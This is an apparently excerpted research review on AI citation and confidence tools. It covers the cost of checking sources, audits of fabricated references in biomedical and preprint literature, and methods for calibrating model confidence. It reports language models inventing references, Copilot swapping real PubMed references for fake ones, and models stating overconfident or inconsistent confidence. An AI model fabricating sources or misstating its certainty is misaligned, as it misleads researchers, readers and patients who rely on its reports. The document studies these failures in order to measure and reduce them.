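The score may also have missed useful work, because it counts changed words regardless of their meaning. In a draft with 150 content words, correcting one wrong number lowers the score from 1 to about 0.993, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style lowers it far more. A participant who checked every claim and found them all supported would have had nothing to change. The analysis also included only 26 people, after the team excluded 12 others who finished the study, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The study shows that a detailed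 display of evidence can make experts more sceptical, but not whether they caught more errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations of AI answers often fail to improve people's decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with little effort. In their example, the AI's answer is that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

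Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of AI explanations, looking for cases where a person with an AI did better than either alone. Explanations clearly achieved this in five tests, which were also the only five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. The match is a little suspicious, since they classified published studies whose results they could already see. But the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check is plausible, and it applies to citations too, which save effort only if checking them is easier than finding the answer oneself.

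Suppose a reader needs ten minutes to research a claim from scratch, and one claim in four has a citation that fails, which is close to the average in the 2023 audit of search engines. After a failed check, she has to do the research anyway. On average, she spends the time for the check plus two and a half minutes on each claim. The times below are invented.

| What the tool provides | Time to check one claim | Average cost per claim | Cost for 20 claims |
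|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | Research from scratch | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Link to a whole paper | 8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Link to the right page | 3 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Quoted passage beside the claim | 0.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |

With these figures, a link to a whole paper is worse than no citation for a reader who intends to check everything. The break-even point is 7.5 minutes per check. Audit effort, the expert's time per claim, therefore measures a difference between tools that citation precision does not, since the citations in the last three rows are equally accurate.

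Most readers can also choose not to check, which can save time. If a missed error takes a reader 30 minutes to put right, she loses an average of 7.5 minutes per claim by not checking. That is less time than checking whole papers takes, but more than checking a page or a quoted passage. If an error would lose her only two minutes, as with a piece of trivia, the average loss is half a minute, which is less than for any option in the table. The people in Pew's data who ignored nearly every source may have been making a reasonable choice for most of their searches.

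By the same calculation, checking can stop being worthwhile as tools improve. If only one claim in fifty is wrong, a reader who doesn't check loses an average of 0.6 minutes per claim, while one who checks a quoted passage loses 0.7 (half a minute for the check, plus a fiftieth of ten minutes). A sensible reader would stop checking and miss the remaining errors. Checking becomes worthwhile again if an error would be much more serious, as in a treatment decision. But readers don't know the error rate, and a polished answer may lead them to underestimate it.

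### Designs that make checking cheaper

Quoting the supporting passage is the most obvious improvement. In Fok and Weld's example, a tool asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, so the reader can verify the answer at a glance. Scientific claims are often harder to verify this way, because even a genuine quotation may omit the dose, the patients or the comparison group. The tool also chooses which passage to quote, and a sentence from a paper's introduction can make a weak result sound strong.

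A quotation therefore works best with a link that opens the source at that passage, so the reader can read the surrounding text. One of the NASA researchers asked for tools to locate claims within papers, because in their experience AI models often make errors by "stripping context". If the software retrieved the paper before writing, it already has the passage, so linking to it should take little extra work. Paywalls are a harder problem, since a reader who can't open the paper can't check the context.

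PaperTrail did part of the comparison for the reader, but one participant called the display cluttered on a small laptop screen, and another said the tool needed to "communicate this value more easily". The software that found the claims recovered 62 and 88 per cent of the reference claims on two test sets, so a reader can't assume that it has listed everything that needs checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing plain source links for simple questions and the full breakdown only for complex or disputed ones, or on request.

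Where sources appear might also affect whether readers open them. Participants in Kim's experiment were slightly less likely to open links when an explanation came with them, although this difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation or making them more prominent. This would be easy to try, but their experiment didn't test it. None of the experiments here compared a bare link with a quoted passage while keeping everything else the same, which would be the most direct test of whether readers check more when checking takes less effort.

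Some claims will take a lot of work to check however the tool is designed. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a model picks one exit as the nearest and draws the path to it. The drawing proves that the path exists, but the reader would need the paths to all three exits to confirm that it is the shortest. Similarly, if a tool claims that a drug is the best available treatment and cites one good trial, the reader can confirm in half a minute that the trial found a benefit, but still has to look up the trials of every other drug to check the claim.

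## What fabricated references do to the scientific literature

A reader who skips a check mostly risks being wrong herself, but an author who skips one can publish the error, which then reaches people who never used the tool. This matters because people often defend tools that make things up by arguing that a warning is enough, since each user is responsible for what they accept.

### Responsibility and prevention

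The defence has merit because the user chose the tool, can often look up a reference in under a minute, and signs the finished paper. Scientific institutions assign responsibility in the same way. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, wrote that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, regardless of how they were produced. GPTZero, which makes detection tools, reproduces his post.

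Blaming the author afterwards doesn't prevent fabricated references, and knowing about hallucination may not either. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he missed a fabricated one the chatbot had added, which a journal editor then questioned. He told Fortune (2026) that he felt "deeply embarrassed" and wondered how people without his expertise would fare.

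Authors may also check references too little because fabricated ones mostly waste other people's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that looking up a reference takes half a minute, that one reference in 200 is fabricated, and that the author spends 30 minutes correcting each fabricated one. Without checking, she loses an average of 0.15 minutes per reference, so checking isn't worth her time. If ten later readers also spend 15 minutes each hunting for the missing paper, the average loss to everyone is 0.9 minutes and checking is worthwhile overall, but the tool's warning reaches only the author.

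We can hold authors responsible and also demand more of the tool. LeCun compared Galactica to driver assistance. Drivers are responsible for their crashes, but we still expect manufacturers to fit working brakes, partly because pedestrians never agreed to the risk.

### People who never saw the warning

In 2022 Michael Black predicted that researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and that later authors would copy the citations, and both now happen. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, learned that a dentistry journal had cited him for a work he didn't recognise. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the work's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. The dentistry journal corrected the reference in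 March 2026. That month, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, one of six scholars falsely cited in a paper that the journal had retracted. She told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she suspected most such citations are never discovered.

Fabricated references probably do more damage by being copied than by giving false credit. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, a practice that the librarian Tay calls dangerous in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Yin and colleagues found that these entries have multiplied since 2024. An author who looks up a fabricated reference may find an entry that exists only because someone else cited the work without checking, and reasonably conclude that the work is real.

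### The Lancet audit

After his own near miss, Topaz set out to measure the problem. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2.47 million open-access papers, dated January 2023 to February 2026, in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They published the results in May as a letter in *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*. The team checked the 97.1 million references, 77 per cent of the total, that had a PubMed identifier. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Further filters, including a language model, removed mismatches caused by formatting faults or loosely abbreviated titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining references, and the team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

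A letter described in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the precision of the program used to find them at 91 per cent, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged may not be fabricated. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed. Retraction Watch reports that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

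Review articles had a fabrication rate 57 per cent higher than that of other papers. This is worrying because many readers rely on a review instead of the studies behind it. Tay points out that when reviews repeatedly summarise one unreliable paper, its findings can come to look like the consensus of a field. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, describes an article in which 18 of 30 references were fake. It also reports that fabricated references have already reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

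### An estimate from unmatched references

Yin and colleagues, also in May 2026, did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and searched for each title in two large databases. A language model helped remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and the team tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references always fail such a search. Their share stayed fairly level until late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline and treated the later excess as fabricated:

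fabricated references in a month ≈ (share unmatched that month − baseline share) × references that month

If 0.5 per cent of references were normally unmatched, and 0.8 per cent were unmatched in a month with a million references, the estimate would be 3,000. The actual estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
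| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Few of the affected papers are obvious junk. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.018 points.

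The usual safeguards caught few fabricated references. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, but the papers they rejected had about 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of fabricated references passed moderation. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

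But Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Both this finding and the bioRxiv comparison could be right if journals stop fabricated references mainly by rejecting whole papers, because the comparison includes only papers that a journal accepted.

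### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits covered PubMed Central, but Yin and colleagues' rate is about twenty times the Lancet audit's. The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013 per cent of the references checked, compared with Yin and colleagues' 0.27 per cent.

Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet team's reliance on PubMed numbers. PubMed doesn't give a number to a paper that doesn't exist, so a fabricated reference could enter the Lancet sample only if it carried another paper's number. Any without a number were among the 23 per cent of references that the team set aside, along with books and websites. Yin and colleagues searched by title, so they didn't need a number. The Lancet team also discarded doubtful cases, because it had to be confident about each reference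 it called fabricated.

The baseline method can overestimate or underestimate fabrication. It counts any rise in the share of unmatched references after 2022 as fabrication, so the estimate would also rise if authors began citing more obscure journals or if databases were slow to list recent papers. But the method also accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it misses the most widely cited fabricated references.

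A smaller study is closer to the higher estimate. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and that reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about one in 62 of all the publications screened, counting only those checked by hand. Yin and colleagues' rise of 1.43 percentage points in PubMed Central corresponds to about one paper in 70. The match is partly luck, because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects, but the Lancet audit's one in 458 for the same year looks like a large undercount.

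### What the audits can't show about cause

Neither audit shows how any individual reference came about. The Lancet letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell authorship), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, but according to Practical Neurology, the analysis could not determine which was responsible. Some fabricated references also predate ChatGPT. Tay traced one that appears in papers dated 2019 and 2021.

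Yin and colleagues have better evidence, though it is still indirect. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same pattern held for individual papers. That could be because careless authors are more likely to use AI. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that changed so much across four archives after 2022, so language models are very probably the main cause of the rise.

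The steepest growth began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Yin and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which came after ChatGPT, made citations easier to generate. This is a little surprising because retrieval normally reduces fabrication, but a large increase in use could outweigh a lower error rate.

### A commentary in PNAS

On 6 July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary about immune tissue around the ageing brain, which two researchers in Israel had published the previous September. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in any public database. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure,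 which broke the journal's rules.

If the two authors' account is right, they began with the identifiers of real papers and Copilot replaced those papers with invented ones. The task didn't need a language model, since ordinary reference software copies the title and authors from the PubMed record. Copilot's developers could have prevented the error by having it do the same. A warning left the checking to the two authors, who didn't do it.

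### What journals and arXiv now do

On 14 May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including fabricated references. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" and considers this enforcement of existing policy. It uses a detection algorithm and reader complaints. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but it would let a collaboration of thousands identify and discipline the member at fault. Some authors who return after a ban must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

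Journals have mostly focused on new submissions. By April 2026, IOP Publishing was screening references in submissions to all its own journals. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January over fake references and does not allow resubmission. In May, *Science* said it already used automated checks, while PLOS was still exploring them.

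Papers already in print get much less attention. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. A later case shows that editors can make the same mistake as authors. On 12 November, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom by the editors of one of its education journals. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the editors couldn't explain how the fake references got there.

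Experts disagree about the right penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, partly to make other authors more careful. Topaz and the ethicist David Resnik think the penalty should depend on what the reference supports. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes. He said a correction may be enough when the references are incidental. That seems fairer to sound research with one bad reference in its introduction. In a review article the references are the data, so even a few fabricated ones can undermine the conclusions. Either rule would require publishers to act far more often than they do now.

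### What automatic checks leave behind

On all these estimates, most papers have no fabricated references, and a program can check whether a cited work exists, so a sceptic could call the problem small and soluble. The newest models also fabricate less, and the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But progress has been uneven. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, since superseded, fabricated 6.57 per cent of its legal citations on ChatGPT's free tier, and that newer models cited more per document. Better models also don't remove the fabricated references already in print.

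The reply is largely right about screening new papers. If a checker wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand, about one manuscript in twenty would have a false alarm, assuming 50 references per manuscript, and the author could resolve it by sending a link. Cleaning up the existing literature is harder. At the same error rate, checking the Lancet audit's 97.1 million references would produce about 97,000 false alarms, 24 times the number of fabricated references the audit found. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the project's greatest technical difficulty.

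Existence checks do not catch unsupported citations, which Yin and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect than fabricated references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch something similar, calling the fabricated references in the Lancet audit the "tip of the iceberg". Screening could even turn fabricated references into unsupported citations, because an author whose reference fails the check can replace it with the closest real paper, which will pass whether or not it supports the sentence.

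## How a model's confidence is estimated and calibrated

A sentence can be false even if the reference it cites exists. Confidence markers apply to the sentence itself, but a tool that displays them needs a way to estimate the confidence levels.

### Scoring a confidence figure

As Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, a well-calibrated model that states 70 per cent confidence on a set of questions gets about 70 per cent of them right. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers usually sort its claims into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculate

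expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of claims in the bin) × |share true − average stated confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. If a tool states ten claims with 90 per cent confidence and seven are true, each true claim contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one contributes 0.9², or 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If the tool had stated 70 per cent confidence, the score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

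| Markers on ten claims, seven of them true | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the true ones, 30% on the false ones | 0.16 | 0.034 |

The markers in the last row are by far the most useful, because they show the reader which claims to check. Yet they have a much higher calibration error than a flat 70 per cent, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader tell which claims are more likely to be wrong. The error also depends on how the claims are binned. Putting all ten in a single bin lowers the error in the last row from 0.16 to 0.02.

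If a claim has probability p of being true and the tool states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The score is lowest, and therefore best, when the tool states the real probability, which makes it a proper scoring rule. A tool that states its overall accuracy p for every claim scores p(1 − p), which serves as a benchmark. A tool that scores lower must be providing information about individual claims. One that scores higher may still rank its claims usefully but give probabilities that are all too high.

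A third measure, the AUROC, depends only on how the confidence figures rank the claims. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which the program already calculates. However, companies that sell access to a model often withhold these probabilities. The probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model that always answers that Paris is the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

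*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method tested, but a calibration error of 0.36. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well but was much too high. The model's reasoning had usually settled on an answer before the model wrote it, so the answer's tokens looked nearly certain.

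A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that "the model has learned how people express confidence", which is different from learning how often it is right. Models asked this way are usually overconfident.

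If a model is consistently overconfident, developers can correct its confidence scores using answers already marked as right or wrong. For example, if only 70 per cent of the claims it marks "90 per cent" are true, the software can display "70 per cent" instead. This correction does not improve how the model ranks claims from most to least likely to be true, and it may fail on questions unlike those used to make it.

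### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m)

where the sum runs over the different meanings m. In the simplest version, p(m) is the share of answers with that meaning. A version for models that reveal their token probabilities uses those instead of counts.

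One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant form called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. If six answers out of ten were G12C and four were G12D, the entropy would be −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. If the software compared only the wording instead of grouping answers by meaning, ten differently worded answers of G12C would also score 2.30.

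Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including a set of life science questions, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. When they asked Llama 2 about the protein STARD10, which carries lipids, it gave a different function almost every time, and the method correctly flagged the answer. The method also wrongly flagged an answer about a satellite television launch, because some answers gave the exact date and others only the year.

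Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the software then has to compare their meanings. The result is an entropy score, not a probability. Before a tool can display a figure such as "80 per cent", its developers must use labelled answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the training text was full of a finding that a journal has since retracted, all ten answers may state it, and the entropy will be zero. Retrieval can cause the same problem, since ten answers based on one misleading document will probably agree with it. Token probabilities and stated confidence are also likely to be high in these cases. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the method's success that inconsistent errors were a main type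 at the time, but they tested Llama 2 and its contemporaries, and the mix of errors may have changed.

### Probes of internal states

A language model internally represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small statistical model that uses such a list to predict whether the language model's answer is right. Unlike the methods above, a probe learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong, so it can in principle flag an error that the language model always makes. This works only if the people marking the answers recognise the error and similar errors appear among their examples.

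Running a probe takes very little compute, but training one requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. In Damani and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, a probe had a calibration error of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 63 per cent, the model's accuracy. The probe had learned roughly how often the model was right overall, but it could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On six other sets of questions, its average calibration error rose to 0.38.

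### Stated and internal confidence

Some models appear to contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' internal numbers that tracked accuracy and was well calibrated. Stated confidence lay along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04), so it could rise or fall with little change in the internal signal. Using the internal signal to adjust stated confidence substantially lowered the calibration error in every model tested.

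This fits the earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues that a hidden instruction can make a model write more assertively. Words such as "clearly" and "probably" are partly a matter of style, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a measurement of confidence. But a model's internal figures aren't always better calibrated than the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues cite work on models trained on human preferences in which the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities.

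Stated confidence figures can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives two answers to the same question, G12C with 80 per cent confidence in one run and G12D with 70 per cent in another. Only one answer can be right, so the figures should total at most 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues found totals above 100 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of question, even after training for calibration.

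### One figure for each claim

Most of these tests used questions with one short answer, but a summary of the research on a drug may contain twenty claims. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A single confidence figure for the whole summary would not show readers which claims to check. A figure of 36 per cent would lead them to doubt many sound claims, while an average of 95 per cent would hide the fact that at least one claim is probably wrong.

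Regenerating a whole answer and comparing the versions can be misleading, because one version may describe a drug's dose and the next its side effects, so they differ without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the method takes a lot of computation, since twenty claims with two questions each would need 120 extra answers.

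### Removing weak claims to meet a target

A tool can also use confidence scores to decide which claims to include in an answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that limits how often an answer contains any false claim. A model splits the answer into claims, and the software gives each one a score. It then removes claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

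To set the threshold, the developers label every claim in n sample answers as true or false. For each answer, they note the highest confidence score of any false claim, because the threshold has to exceed that score to remove every false claim. They sort these scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. Goo and colleagues used the same formula to set the cut-off for their citation checker.

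Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and their most confident false claims score 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. With α at 20 per cent, the position is 10 × 0.8, or the eighth. The tool removes every claim that scores 0.62 or less, which cleans eight of the nine answers. If a new question comes from the same pool, the score for its most confident false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions relative to these nine. It therefore falls in one of the first eight, where the filter removes it, with a probability of 80 per cent:

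P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random. But when the scores are poor, the filter has to remove many true claims to remove the false ones, so the reader gets less information. Repeated errors can also cause true claims to be removed, because these errors get high scores. If more than a fraction α of the labelled answers contain such errors, the threshold rises so far that almost no claims remain.

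Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 items from each of three datasets, scoring each claim by how many of five alternative answers repeated it. About a quarter of the original biographies contained no false claims. Filtering out roughly half of all claims raised this share to about 80 per cent. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the filter left in his newspaper and his teaching but removed his date of birth and his award nominations. On questions people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

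The guarantee requires the new question and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of questions. If the threshold was set on textbook questions, the guarantee does not cover questions about last month's preprints. The labels must also be correct, and the step that merges the claims must not add or drop any.

The target also applies only on average, across questions and across possible sets of labelled answers. When the team used half of each dataset to set thresholds, the share of clean answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits. A tool could meet an 80 per cent target with 95 per cent clean answers in biochemistry and 50 per cent in pharmacology, if it received twice as many biochemistry questions as pharmacology questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes this weakness and describes a remedy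 from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), which extends the guarantee to separate groups of questions.

Defining a correct answer is another difficulty in science. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method counts an answer as factual if every claim in it is factual. The filter could remove a step from an argument and leave a conclusion that no longer follows from the remaining text. It could also remove an uncertain sentence about a trial that found no benefit, leaving an answer that is true but one-sided.

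### Training a model to state better figures

Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns nothing, so the model has every incentive to guess. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

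where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 per cent.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The first term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, and the second penalizes it for stating a confidence other than p. Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

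Researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. A well-calibrated model should be less confident when these paragraphs are missing. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including graduate-level science questions.

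| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Results were similar in a second experiment, on mathematics, where calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26 and accuracy differed by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

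But an error of 0.03 makes the markers seem more informative than they were. The model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by giving 62 per cent for every answer, so its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. On the other datasets, stated confidence and accuracy differed by 21 points on average, which is too much for a marker that a doctor might rely on.

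*RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness, aiming to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". This kind of training needs questions whose answers a program can mark, which rules out many scientific questions.

### Calibration of models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence for each answer. Some questions were about moving objects or exact arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A further 50 were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

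Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, had the worst score, 0.367. Larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation.

A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost level with the best models. The volunteer answered 70.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the proportion answered correctly, would have scored 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer improved on that baseline by about half and Gemini by just over a quarter. With only one volunteer this is a weak comparison, but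 it suggests that Gemini's score came more from its accuracy than from giving lower confidence to its wrong answers.

The same models do much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its organisers report calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results for 1 May 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46 per cent and a calibration error of 51 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had 44 per cent and 38 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 36 per cent and 47 points. If Gemini's gap was about the same at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence was about 97 per cent.

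An earlier version of the article reports an error of 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but in *ConfidenceBench* the model was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The exam's organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions with tempting wrong answers. Some of the official answers are also wrong. The article reports an outside estimate that about 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions would be marked as overconfident. Measured calibration therefore depends on the set of questions, so a science tool's calibration needs to be measured on the questions its own users ask.

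The top models on the exam have become more accurate and better calibrated, but the most accurate model is still not the best calibrated. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. By December 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' page for the exam had 55 per cent accuracy and an error of 39 points. The model in second place had 47 per cent accuracy and an error of 20 points, the lowest on the list.

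Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the newest models. It measures how many of the questions a model fails to answer correctly get a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. This suggests that the model can detect when it lacks a fact, but it doesn't show whether answers given with a stated confidence of 80 per cent would be correct 80 per cent of the time.

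### Confident reports of weak studies

All these scores measure model uncertainty. Suppose a tool writes that a trial with 20 participants found that a supplement shortened colds, and marks the sentence "95 per cent". The marker is the estimated probability that the trial reported this, and it can be perfectly calibrated even if the supplement doesn't work. If effects reported by such small trials are real 40 per cent of the time, the chance that this one is real is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38 per cent, plus at most five points for the possibility that the tool misread the trial. A reader who takes 95 per cent as the chance that the supplement works will be far too confident.

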